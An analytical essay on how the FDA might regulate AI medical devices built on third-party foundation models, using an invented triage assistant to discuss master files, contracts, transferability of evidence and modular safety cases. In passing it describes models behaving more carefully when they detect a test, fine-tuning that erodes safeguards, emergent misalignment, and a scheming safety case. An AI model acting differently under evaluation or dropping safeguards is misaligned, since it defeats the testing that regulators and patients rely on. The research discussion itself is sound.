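Device makers in the United States must already run a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, checking and correcting their products. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) points out that these rules already cover user feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvements. AdvaMed, a larger trade group, and Olympus, which makes endoscopes, also oppose a separate system for AI. Olympus and the trade groups' members would have to pay to meet new duties.

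These comments responded to a 2025 FDA request about monitoring AI devices, not to the 2026 paper, and they don't address master files. They support the product-only view indirectly, since a regulator has less need for a supplier's evidence if the device maker's procedures reliably catch bad products. AdvaMed had made a broader claim after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed told the agency the current framework was probably sufficient for generative AI, because manufacturers must already show how they control variation in a device's outputs.

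The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and model providers, responded to the 2026 paper. The Chamber supports rigorous testing but objects to broad claims of "competency", which might imply that a device has human-like ability. It would rather see devices tested on specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care.

MDMA concedes that some models may need special monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, MDMA distinguishes locked models, which may need no monitoring after release, from models that keep updating themselves on new data. Oxbow's model fits neither description well, because it doesn't learn from Fernhill's patients but Oxbow can replace it. Lenz also notes that the quality rules require a maker to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but that a generative AI device can get worse without any distinct change.

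Hospitals are less confident in the existing rules. The American Hospital Association complains that the FDA's system for reporting injuries has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no details specific to AI, so a report of a drug dose the AI made up could look much like a report of a broken screen. The association wants manufacturers to do more of the monitoring, which would spare its members the expense. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, also says vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but she told MedTech Dive, "that's not always happening."

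The American College of Radiology departs furthest from the view that only the finished product should be judged. Al-Faruque reports that the college asked the FDA for guidance on evaluating foundation models themselves, including their documentation. The college also has an interest, since it offered the FDA the help of its own institute, which works on monitoring AI in radiology.

### Getting the evidence by contract

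Someone who wanted to regulate only the product could still accept that Fernhill needs some things from Oxbow. Fernhill could ask for them in its contract. Besides audit rights and notice of updates, Hall Render advises companies to check their terms on versions, incident response and contingency plans. Applied to Fernhill, the main terms might work like this:

- Oxbow keeps running the exact version that Fernhill tested, for perhaps 18 months, so that Fernhill's results still describe the product.
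- Oxbow gives notice of a new version early enough for Fernhill to repeat its tests before switching.
- An independent auditor searches Oxbow's training data for Fernhill's test questions and reports only the number of matches.
- Oxbow warns Fernhill when another customer reports a dangerous fault.

Such a contract would have advantages over a master file. Fernhill could choose the questions, read the answers, and claim damages if Oxbow broke a promise. The same terms would work for a company selling tutoring or recruitment software, where there may be no regulator to hold a file.

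But Fernhill would need bargaining power. If thousands of products use Oxbow's model, Oxbow may offer most customers standard terms and decline to negotiate. Hall Render and Innolitics, which both sell advice to device makers, tell them to pursue these protections, but neither gives an example of a developer that agreed to them. The FDA couldn't enforce the contract because it wouldn't be a party to it, and it would see Oxbow's answers only if the contract let Fernhill pass them on.

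If 30 customers each sent an auditor, Oxbow would also have to open its records 30 times. It could save effort by letting one trusted auditor report to all of them, but this arrangement would be close to a master file with a private company in the regulator's place.

### What product tests can miss

The comparison with doctors only partly supports judging the product alone. Doctors have to graduate from medical school as well as pass exams, so licensing boards have evidence about both their training and their performance.

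Fernhill can test only a tiny share of what patients might type. Combining 200 complaints, 50 medicines, ten age groups and five conversation lengths gives 500,000 cases, without counting different wordings. A test set of 5,000 conversations would cover at most 1% of them. The assistant will handle many cases in much the same way, so Fernhill doesn't need to test them all, but it has to guess which ones are alike.

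Rare faults are easy to miss. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, 5,000 randomly chosen test conversations have about a 61% chance of including no example. Fernhill would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. An AI scorer might make that practical, but the invented patients would also have to resemble real ones. WSGR notes that the FDA has asked how device makers should account for differences between synthetic and real data.

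Oxbow's records could make the search much shorter. Suppose the fault occurs only when a patient mentions blood thinners early in a long conversation, and even then in only one of every 20 such conversations. If Fernhill knew that, it could run 60 of these conversations and have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

Some faults might stay hidden no matter how many tests Fernhill ran. If the model were more careful whenever a conversation looked like a test, a larger test would produce more of the same careful answers. Shadow deployment would help because the messages would come from real patients, but it would cover only the patients who arrived during the trial.

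Contamination can mislead Fernhill even when every answer is correct. Suppose the assistant gets 900 of 1,000 public test questions right. If 400 of them were in the training data and the model remembered the answers, it got 500 of the other 600 right, or 83%, but Fernhill sees only the 90%. If the model can complete a test question word for word from its first half, it has probably seen the question before. If it can't, Fernhill has learned very little. New questions would help, and the FDA has asked whether independent organizations could keep test sets secure.

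### What Fernhill could never recover by testing

The table sorts the main items in the FDA's suggested master file by what testing would reveal.

| Oxbow's records | What Fernhill can learn by testing | What it can't learn by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Practical limits, such as how long a conversation the model can handle | Most details of the design |
| Training data | Some effects on the model's answers | The sources, and whether the data contained particular test questions |
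| Evaluations | Its own scores on similar tests | Which tests Oxbow ran, and the results it never published |
| Known failures | Those that its tests happen to trigger | Those that only Oxbow or its other customers have seen |
| Safeguards | Which requests the model refuses now | Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter that Oxbow can change |
| Updates and logs | Nothing about Oxbow's plans | What Oxbow intends to change, how much notice it will give, and which records it keeps |

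Fernhill can probably do without most details of the model's architecture, because the assistant affects patients through what it does. It could get promises about updates and logs by contract. The history of the training data and of Oxbow's own tests is harder to replace, because it helps Fernhill decide how far to trust its own test results.

Oxbow's knowledge of its training data is limited too. The FDA has acknowledged that generative AI developers typically can't know everything in their datasets because of their size, so a master file couldn't fully describe what the model had learned from. But unlike Fernhill, Oxbow can check whether a particular test question appears in the data it has kept.

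## Whether evidence about a model carries over to products built on it

The four views differ first on how far Oxbow's test results apply to Fernhill's assistant. A regulator could assess one file and rely on it thousands of times if the results hold for any product built on the model. If they hold only for the bare model, Fernhill has to test everything again and the file saves it little work. The FDA has been discussing much the same question since 2021 for computer simulations of how drugs behave in the body.

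### Master files for drug simulations

A company that wants to sell a generic drug normally has to show that it is bioequivalent to the original, which roughly means that the same amount of the drug reaches its target at the same rate. Companies usually show this by giving both products to volunteers and measuring the drug in their blood. A simulation can sometimes replace such a study. It might predict the concentration in the blood hour by hour from how fast a tablet dissolves, how the gut absorbs the drug and how quickly the liver removes it.

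These simulations take a lot of work to build, and FDA reviewers examine each one in detail. *Introduction and Overview of the Model Master File* (Fang, 2025) argues for reusing them. Fang, who works in the FDA's generic drug office, notes that the agency receives nearly 1,000 generic applications a year and that several companies often copy the same original drug. A shared simulation would avoid duplicate work and make reviews more consistent, which are the same benefits lawyers expect from a foundation model's file.

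The FDA developed the idea at three workshops it ran with the Center for Research on Complex Generics. In 2021 participants discussed what a model master file could be and how a company might share one. In 2022 they discussed practical ways to develop one, and in May 2024 they met for two days to discuss how the FDA could use these files.

The FDA's January 2025 request for public comments, *Use of a Type V Drug Master File for Model Master File*, defines a model master file as a set of information and data on a computer model or modelling platform, supported by sufficient verification and validation. Verification checks that the software calculates correctly, and validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements. The model might represent one drug product or provide a framework for all products taken by the same route.

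The notice proposes using Type V drug master files for these models. Several generic drug companies could rely on one model if they used it "for the same context of use", and the file could support their applications but not replace them. *Model Master File* (Tsakalozou, 2025), a set of slides by an FDA scientist speaking in a personal capacity, lists machine learning and AI among the methods such a file could cover.

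It is hard to tell how much companies have used the system, so it is a better source of principles than of results. The notice mentions applicants that "have submitted" such files, which implies that a few existed by January 2025, but it gives no number. In the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the section on simulation evidence in generic drugs describes new models and new advice on inhaled drugs but does not mention model master files.

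### A file is adequate only for a stated use

The most useful of those principles came from a panel at the May 2024 workshop. According to *Considering Opportunities and Challenges When Implementing the Model Master File Framework* (Tsakalozou, Fang and colleagues, 2025), Erin Skoda of the FDA said that a master file can be adequate only for its intended purpose. The holder would have to state the model's context of use clearly, and each applicant would have to take note of it. Flora Musuamba Tshinanu, speaking for the European Medicines Agency, added that the holder should revise the statement whenever new data arrive or the question changes.

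In Tsakalozou's slides, a context of use has three parts: the question the model should answer, how much the model influences the decision, and what would happen if the decision were wrong. For Fernhill, the question might be whether the model recognizes emergencies in written messages. The model's influence would be large if the FDA relied on Oxbow's results instead of a trial with patients, and small if those results only confirmed the trial. A wrong decision could leave someone at home with a heart attack. All three parts would be different if a hospital used the same model to draft appointment letters.

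An example from drug development shows why the use matters. McAllister, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Physiologically Based Biopharmaceutics Modelling*, report on a meeting of industry scientists and regulators in London in November 2024. A speaker from AstraZeneca said that a simulation with an average prediction error of up to 50% is good enough when a company is choosing which candidate drug to develop, but that the error should typically be no more than 20% before the company uses the simulation in a regulatory application. The same simulation, with a 35% error, would therefore be adequate for the first purpose but not the second.

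Accuracy can also vary within a single simulation. At the same meeting, a Pfizer scientist presented a model of fluconazole, an antifungal drug. It predicted the peak concentration in the blood to within about 20% for almost every dose and form of the drug. But for the oral solution, it overestimated total exposure, the amount of drug in the blood over time, by 18% to 80%. According to the report, regulators would probably not accept this model in place of a human study, at least without further discussion. A file that gave only the peak figures would have made the model look much more accurate than it was.

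### What drug companies can reuse

Companies can still reuse a model for different purposes, as Sivacharan Kollipara of the drug company Dr. Reddy's illustrated at the 2024 workshop. A company might first use a simulation to learn whether a volunteer's sex affects the comparison between a generic and the original. It could later use the same simulation to work out how much the tablet's dissolution speed can vary before patients are affected, to run virtual bioequivalence studies, and to predict interactions with other drugs. Kollipara made a separate assessment of the risk of relying on the model for each use.

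Some parts of a simulation are easier to reuse than others. *Regulatory and Industry Perspective on the Model Master File Framework* (Walenga, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of dexamethasone, a steroid, in the eye. Researchers first used it for a liquid suspension. They then took its figures for how the drug spreads through eye tissue and successfully used them in a model of an ointment. This makes sense because the tissue is the same whichever product delivers the drug.

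Models carry over less readily between inhalers. Ross Walenga of the FDA warned that a model of an inhaler that sprays a dissolved drug might not suit one that sprays suspended particles, since the two may deposit the drug in different parts of the lung. A model of an inhaler with one active ingredient might not suit one with several.

Another FDA scientist, Bhagwant Rege, suggested a division that follows from these examples. The master file could hold the parts of the model that describe the human body and the drug substance, and the applicant would supply the parts specific to its formulation. AstraZeneca's Markus Fridén went further, proposing that each module of a large simulation have its own file. Reviewers could then see which modules they had already accepted and spend their time on the new ones.

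The workshop participants were less sure how to manage this in practice. Kollipara asked what would happen to applications when the holder amended its model, because different applicants might be relying on different versions. Kollipara and Timothy Nicholas of Pfizer both said that companies still worried about protecting their intellectual property, even though applicants wouldn't see the file. Panelists also found it hard to predict how shared models would affect the consulting firms that now build them. Nicholas and Tshinanu thought that the FDA and applicants might struggle to judge whether a file adequate for one application was adequate for the next.

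Experience with individual simulations suggests that they are right to worry. McAllister and colleagues report that regulators reject between half and two thirds of submitted models of one common type, which links a drug product's properties to the drug's concentration in the blood. One of the top three reasons is that the company validated the model only on batches that turned out to be bioequivalent, which doesn't show whether the model would recognize a batch that wasn't. Oxbow could make the same mistake by testing its model only on patients whose emergencies were obvious.

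The European Medicines Agency has run into the same difficulty when giving opinions on new methods, including simulations. Each opinion covers a stated context of use, and the agency publishes the favourable ones so that other companies can rely on them. According to Walenga and colleagues, requests that involved simulations rose from three in 2019 to seven in 2023, and a badly defined context of use was among the common problems. In one case, the agency gave a positive opinion on using certain antibodies to select people for trials of drugs to prevent type 1 diabetes, after working with the applicant to refine the intended use, the method and the data.

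### How a deployer can change a model's safety

A foundation model is harder to divide into reusable parts than a drug simulation. Rege could separate the body from the tablet because the simulation has different equations for each. Oxbow can't hand over one part of its model that recognizes emergencies and another that holds a conversation, because the same billions of numbers produce both. When Fernhill changes something, neither company can work out by reasoning alone which of Oxbow's results still apply. Researchers have measured the effects of several common changes, mostly by running the same tests before and after each change.

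The deepest change is fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model a little further on its own examples. Fernhill might do this with transcripts of good triage calls. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests the model complied with rose from about 0.3% to about 16%, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial differences in how they ran the fine-tuning could also produce quite different safety results. So even if Oxbow filed a study of how fine-tuning affects its model, the study might not predict the effects of Fernhill's fine-tuning.

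Training a model on one subject can damage its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. On a small set of chosen questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A control model trained on the same code, but in conversations where the user had asked for insecure code for a class, did not become misaligned. Few deployers would train a model on anything like this, but the result means that Fernhill couldn't limit its retesting to the topics it had trained on.

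In the invented example, Fernhill doesn't fine-tune Oxbow's model, but it does add instructions in what developers call a system prompt. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a few extra instructions can matter in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. When the researchers added a prompt telling the models to use only validated clinical information and admit uncertainty, the average fell to 44%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 53% to 23%. A master file with either GPT-4o figure would have been badly wrong for a product that used the other prompt.

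Fernhill also gives the model a library of hospital protocols to consult. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested 11 models on more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without documents to draw on. Most of the models gave more unsafe answers with the documents. Llama 3 8B, one of the safest without them, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. The models sometimes gave unsafe answers even when the documents were harmless, so unsafe documents don't fully explain the increase. Hospital protocols differ from the general documents in this experiment, so the results are weak evidence about Fernhill's library, but they are a good reason to test the model with the library attached.

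The language patients write in matters too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes, led by Singapore's, tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. How well the safeguards held up varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI judges that scored the answers, compared with human reviewers. If Oxbow used an AI judge that worked well in English, its results could overstate or understate safety in other languages.

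Even within English, wording can change a model's advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in nine ways that should have made no medical difference, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. Four models became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home. For a triage assistant, this is under-escalation, which is more dangerous than over-escalation.

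The study closest to Fernhill's product, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), compared how the same models performed when researchers prompted them and when members of the public did. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people using their usual sources. Participants often left out important details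 or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

Neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients predicted these results. This casts doubt on the usefulness of Oxbow's file, which would probably contain such tests, and on Fernhill's plan to write several thousand fictional patients.

These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Several of the researchers also chose unusually difficult tests, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often real products fail. The experiments do show that routine changes by a deployer can shift a safety result by more than the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. Such changes can also improve safety, as the added prompt did, so Oxbow's figures could make Fernhill's assistant look more dangerous than it is.

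### The same failure rates in two products

Even if none of these changes affects the model, a result can mislead because two products receive different messages. Suppose Oxbow's file reports that the model gives dangerous advice in response to 0.03% of routine messages and 3% of emergencies. Oxbow tested the model on a mixture of 90% routine messages and 10% emergencies. Fernhill's patients are sicker, and only 40% of their messages are routine.

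| | Routine messages | Emergencies | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for each type | 0.03% | 3% | |
| Share of Oxbow's test | 90% | 10% | 0.327% |
| Share of Fernhill's messages | 40% | 60% | 1.812% |

The overall failure rate is the sum of each message type's failure rate multiplied by its share of the messages. For Oxbow's test this is 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 3%, or 0.327%. For Fernhill it is 0.4 × 0.03% + 0.6 × 3%, or 1.812%, which is about 5.5 times higher. In 10,000 messages, Fernhill should expect about 181 dangerous answers, compared with 33 at the rate in Oxbow's test. If only 20% of a product's messages were emergencies, its failure rate would still be 0.624%, almost double the rate in Oxbow's test.

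An FDA reviewer with Oxbow's file and Fernhill's application could do this calculation in a minute, because the file contains the two failure rates and the application should describe the patients. Fernhill knows its patients but can't read the file. If Oxbow's public model card gives only the overall failure rate of 0.327%, Fernhill can't work out the two rates, because many different pairs produce the same average.

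Fernhill could calculate limits on its own failure rate only if Oxbow also disclosed its 90:10 mixture of routine and emergency messages. If every failure had occurred in routine messages, the routine rate would be about 0.363% and Fernhill's overall rate would be about 0.145%. If every failure had occurred in emergencies, the emergency rate would be 3.27% and Fernhill's overall rate would be 1.962%. Fernhill still couldn't tell whether its assistant would be safer than Oxbow's headline figure suggested or fail up to six times as often.

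The reviewer's figure of 1.812% is only a first estimate because it assumes that the model handles Fernhill's emergencies as well as it handled Oxbow's. If Oxbow's test emergencies were short and clearly written, and Fernhill's patients describe theirs over 20 confused messages, the true rate of dangerous answers in emergencies might be 6%, which would make the overall rate 3.612%. But Fernhill's filters might catch most of the dangerous answers. If they reduced the emergency rate to 1%, the overall rate would be 0.612%.

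The reviewer would also need to know how many emergencies Oxbow had tested. The 3% failure rate is fairly precise if it comes from 300 failures in 10,000 emergencies. But if it comes from three failures in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put Fernhill's overall rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5%. Developers have less reason to test many emergencies if few of their customers deal with them, so the figures that matter most to Fernhill may be the least precise in the file.

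Fernhill could check whether the rates carry over by repeating part of Oxbow's test. Suppose it ran 1,000 of Oxbow's emergency messages through the finished assistant, with its instructions, library and filters in place. If the 3% failure rate still held, about 30 would fail. A result of 28 or 35 would give the FDA some reason to trust the rest of Oxbow's emergency results, while 80 would mean something Fernhill added had made the model worse. Fernhill would need access to Oxbow's messages or a similar set, and it would still have to test separately whether real patients' messages resemble the test messages.

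### What travels and what doesn't

Evidence about the model's history carries over best. If Oxbow's training data contained a particular medical test, that remains true whatever Fernhill builds, as long as Fernhill uses the version the file describes. Evidence about the model's behaviour carries over less well, and Fernhill can rely on it less when it leaves out more of the product.

| Evidence in Oxbow's file | How well it carries over | What Fernhill would have to add |
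|---|---|---|
| Sources of the training data, and any overlap with medical tests | Well, for the same version | Details of any data it used for fine-tuning |
| Architecture and the longest conversation the model can handle | Well | Any lower limit in its own software |
| Known failures | Well as a warning, poorly as a measure of how often they occur | Tests of whether its design prevents them |
| Failure rates for each type of message | Fairly well if Fernhill changes little | Its own mixture of messages, and a repeat of some of the tests |
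| One overall failure rate | Poorly | Its own measurement |
| How often the model refuses dangerous requests | Poorly after fine-tuning, or with new documents or languages | The same tests on the finished assistant |
| Accuracy on written medical cases | Poorly as a guide to how patients will fare | A study with people using the assistant |

This supports the FDA's plan to keep judging the finished device, because Fernhill has to produce the evidence in the right-hand column itself. But evidence about the model's history carries over best, and Fernhill can't recover that history by testing, so Oxbow's file would still be useful.

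How well evidence carries over from a model to its products also limits what a regulator could certify before anyone applies. A finding about the training data could serve all 3,000 products that use Oxbow's model. To find the model safe for medical advice, the regulator would have to specify the patients, languages and instructions covered, and the finding would then describe something close to a single product. Between these extremes, the regulator could accept failure rates for named types of message if each applicant repeated some of the tests.

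Whether the evidence carries over also depends on how detailed the file is. The FDA's suggested contents include medical test results and performance in different groups of patients, but a developer could satisfy both with a few averages. To be useful for products that the developer hasn't seen, the file would need the results for each type of message and each language, the number of tests behind them, and the exact instructions and tools the model had at the time. Model master files already have something similar. In the slides, Tsakalozou asks the holder for the model and data files, along with a guide that lists the version and source of each, so that reviewers can check what the holder tested.

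## Whether a safety case can rest on evidence its author has not seen

Fernhill would have to make its own argument that the triage assistant is safe without reading Oxbow's file, which can be only part of that argument, however detailed it is. Engineers who build trains and aircraft also rely on their suppliers' conclusions, and they have developed rules for doing so.

### How a safety case is built

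A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this train can stop within 800 metres". Engineers divide it into narrower claims, for instance that the brakes apply enough force and that the driver gets the warning in time, until they can support each one directly with a test, a calculation or an inspection. The argument is the reasoning that connects the narrow claims to the broad one. The case must also state its context, because a train that stops within 800 metres on dry rails might need a much greater distance on wet ones.

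Safety-critical industries often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which *ACCESS* (2024) explains. Claims are called goals, evidence is called solutions, and a strategy is the reasoning that connects smaller goals to the larger one they support.

Engineers also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim even when the evidence for it is genuine. For example, if the test train had new brake pads, the result might not hold for worn ones. The engineers can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the train so the defeater no longer matters, or admit that it remains.

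### How one safety case borrows from another

The main method for letting one safety argument rely on another comes from aviation. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) considered aircraft whose functions share a set of computers that engineers can rearrange. A safety case for one fixed arrangement would need replacing after every change, and a case for every possible arrangement would cost too much. Kelly proposed dividing the case into modules, so that an argument in one could cite a claim supported in another.

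Each module needs an interface that lists the claims it supports, its evidence, its context, and what it needs other modules to establish. To combine two modules, engineers match a claim one needs with a claim the other supports. They check that the context and evidence on both sides are consistent, and that everything one module cites in the other exists. They record the match in a contract. As long as both sides keep to the contract, a supplier can change how it supports its claim without forcing its customers to redo their cases.

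Kelly warns that checking consistency is much harder than it sounds. A test report in one module might rely on two parts failing independently, while a diagram in the other module shows that both depend on the same power supply. The interface therefore has to expose all the context and name all the evidence, including anything that appears deep in the argument. Kelly's example of what can otherwise go wrong is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from the slower Ariane 4, couldn't handle its horizontal speed.

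A master file reveals less to the applicant than Kelly's method requires. Kelly would let a supplier withhold some internal detail, but Fernhill wouldn't see even the names of Oxbow's tests. Strictly, Fernhill couldn't combine the two cases itself. The FDA could, because it would have both Oxbow's file and Fernhill's application.

### Safety cases at AI companies

AI developers mostly write safety cases to support their own decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, used a definition of "developer" that excluded companies building products on someone else's model. Safety cases have since become prominent in leading developers' safety policies, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

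In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a review process in which another member of the team writes a dissenting report that the people running the training must answer. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims in the case.

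OpenAI's reviewers and auditors can therefore examine the evidence, but Fernhill cannot. OpenAI also writes these safety cases to decide whether to continue training a model. Fernhill would learn little about how a model handles chest pain from a finding that the model stayed inside its test environment.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse a developer's safety case for another company's product. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Google DeepMind had published a safety case on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people overseeing it. Google DeepMind argued there that the model was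 too poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation to cause severe harm inside Google by scheming.

RobotCorp couldn't use this case for several reasons. It relied on Google's oversight of the model, which a customer doesn't receive. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The evidence also had known weaknesses, such as comparisons with human performance that gave the opposite result on two of five tasks.

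The team learned all this by reading the case. If Google DeepMind had put it in a master file and told customers only that scheming couldn't cause severe harm, RobotCorp might have relied on a claim that was about Google's offices and that allowed 100 times as much damage. The exercise was small and RobotCorp was invented, but the safety case was real. The exercise is the most direct evidence here of what can go wrong when a deployer relies on a conclusion without its context.

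### The triage assistant's case in six claims

Suppose Fernhill wants to show that the assistant gives dangerous advice at most 1% of the time when an adult describes an emergency in English on a hospital's website. Fernhill would need a separate argument about whether the assistant sends too many people to hospital. The case might have six claims, using the invented 3% failure rate from Oxbow's file.

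| Claim | Who supports it | Evidence | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fernhill has identified the ways the assistant could endanger patients | Both | Fernhill's own analysis and Oxbow's list of known failures | Oxbow's list covers this kind of use |
| 2. Oxbow's model gives dangerous advice in at most 3% of emergencies | Oxbow | Test results in the file | Version, language, patients, length of conversation and settings |
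| 3. The emergencies in Oxbow's test were not in the training data | Oxbow | A search of the data | Version, and the exact set of test questions |
| 4. Fernhill's instructions, protocols and filters prevent at least two-thirds of those dangerous answers | Fernhill | Tests of the finished assistant | The tests include mistakes that this model really makes |
| 5. Real patients describe their symptoms well enough for the results to apply, and they understand the advice | Fernhill | A study with members of the public | The study's participants resemble the hospital's patients |
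| 6. The assistant runs on the version in the file, for a use that Oxbow permits | Both | Oxbow's terms and version records, and Fernhill's regular checks | The file, the contract and the product name the same version |

Claims 2 and 4 together give the main figure of 1%, which is a third of 3%. Claim 2 depends on claim 3 because of the risk of contamination. Claim 5 extends the result from test messages to patients, and is probably the weakest of the six because models in the British trial did much worse with members of the public than with researchers.

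Four assumptions connect Oxbow's claims to Fernhill's:

- Version. Claims 2 and 3 lapse if Oxbow tested version 4.1 and Fernhill's assistant runs on 4.2. Barrett and colleagues wrote a similar rule into RobotCorp's draft case, under which an updated agent would lose its permission to add code to products until the company had validated it again.
- Language. If Oxbow tested only in English, a hospital that offered the assistant in Spanish would fall outside the case.
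- Settings. Oxbow might have tested conversations of up to 20 messages, with no documents attached and no further training by the customer. Fernhill attaches a protocol library, so claim 2 doesn't strictly apply until Fernhill has repeated some of the tests with the library in place.
- Permitted uses. Oxbow might allow customers to give health information but forbid advice about whether to seek emergency care. It would then be hard for Fernhill to present the file as support for exactly that use.

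Fernhill could avoid borrowing claims 2 and 3 by writing new emergencies and testing the finished assistant on them. If the assistant gave no dangerous answers in 299 representative emergencies, Fernhill could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only about 22% of the time, so Fernhill would probably need a larger test that allowed for a few failures. Fernhill could afford this, and Oxbow's figures would then mostly confirm something Fernhill could measure itself.

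Claim 1 is different. Fernhill can cite a failure rate without reading the tests behind it, but it can't design around a list of failures it hasn't read. And 299 randomly chosen emergencies could easily miss the rare ones.

Barrett and colleagues suggest recording this distinction by having the decision-maker list everything in the case that they don't fully understand and note whether the decision depends on it. They can reasonably not know how an evaluation works internally if only the result matters. If the decision depends on something they only partly understand, they must resolve it, defer to someone else for a stated reason, or not make the decision. Executives already defer to engineers in this way, but they can usually ask to see the engineers' work. Fernhill would have to defer to the FDA and Oxbow without that option.

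### Fernhill cannot check whether the assumptions match

Oxbow might have counted a test message as an emergency only if it named an obvious symptom, such as crushing chest pain. Fernhill's patients often write something vaguer, like "I feel strange and my arm is heavy". The 3% figure would then be accurate for Oxbow's test but wouldn't apply to Fernhill's patients, and Fernhill couldn't know this.

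Published conditions of use would prevent some of these mistakes. Other industries already expect them. Barrett and colleagues cite the safety manuals for certain electronic components, the stated assumptions of use for car parts not designed for a particular car, and the "safety application conditions" for railway equipment. They want AI developers to supply the same kind of document, stating when each claim holds and what the customer must do to keep it true. Oxbow could publish such conditions without revealing how it trained the model.

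The conditions would include only assumptions that Oxbow had noticed, though, so they would leave out vague descriptions if Oxbow had never thought about them. An FDA reviewer might notice the omission, because the reviewer could compare Oxbow's test messages with Fernhill's account of its patients.

The FDA could then tell Fernhill what it had found the file adequate for. Drug applicants learn whether a file is adequate for their application. A more useful finding for Fernhill would be that the file supports the 3% figure for version 4.1, for adults writing in English, in conversations of up to 20 messages that name at least one specific symptom. Fernhill could compare each part of that finding with its product. If it later wanted to sell the assistant to a children's hospital, it would know that the finding didn't cover that use.

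This works well for assumptions that somebody has recognized, but it does little about those that both Oxbow and the reviewer overlook. For those, Fernhill would still need to repeat a sample of Oxbow's tests on its own product.

### Fernhill cannot repair a fault that only Oxbow may read about

If the FDA followed its practice for drugs, it would explain a fault in the file to Oxbow and tell Fernhill only the general subject. Fernhill would know that its safety case had a gap but not where the gap was.

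The RobotCorp exercise shows what Fernhill would lose. Once the team knew why Google DeepMind's case didn't fit, it limited the agent to writing code for product development. It planned to monitor that code and to make the robots safer in case bad code got through. Even then, the team didn't decide to use the agent, only to invest in better controls and more evidence. A company told only that the supplier's evidence was inadequate couldn't have made most of these changes.

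One compromise, drawn from modular safety cases, is to describe a fault by the claim it affects. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding agreements for AI agents, uses an assurance case to link each assumption to the conditions that support it and to whoever is responsible for those conditions. If a payment company changes its access policy, for example, an engineer can trace which contracts depended on the old one. Similarly, the FDA could tell Fernhill that claim 2 was no longer supported for conversations longer than 20 messages. Fernhill could then pass patients to a nurse after 20 messages, without needing to know which test had exposed the problem or why the model behaved that way.

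Some faults would be harder to describe safely. If a phrase made the model drop its safeguards, Fernhill might need to know the phrase to build a filter, but Oxbow would have good reason to tell as few people as possible. Oxbow could fix the model or block the phrase on its own computers, and Fernhill would have to wait until it did. If AI filings had an open part, as European drug master files do, a regulator could at least make Oxbow tell its customers that the problem existed.

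### Each company may think the other has covered a hazard

Suppose Oxbow states in its file that customers should add their own protection for patients who mention an overdose, while Fernhill assumes that Oxbow's safeguards already protect these patients. Each company's safety case would look complete on its own, but a patient who has just taken too many tablets might get a refusal to discuss drugs, with no advice to call an ambulance.

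Kelly allows two modules to support each other if they do so on separate parts of the argument. Here the two companies rely on each other for the same claim, so nothing supports it. This problem is old in safety engineering. Kelly also discusses it as a difficulty of dividing responsibility in a paper on contracts between safety cases.

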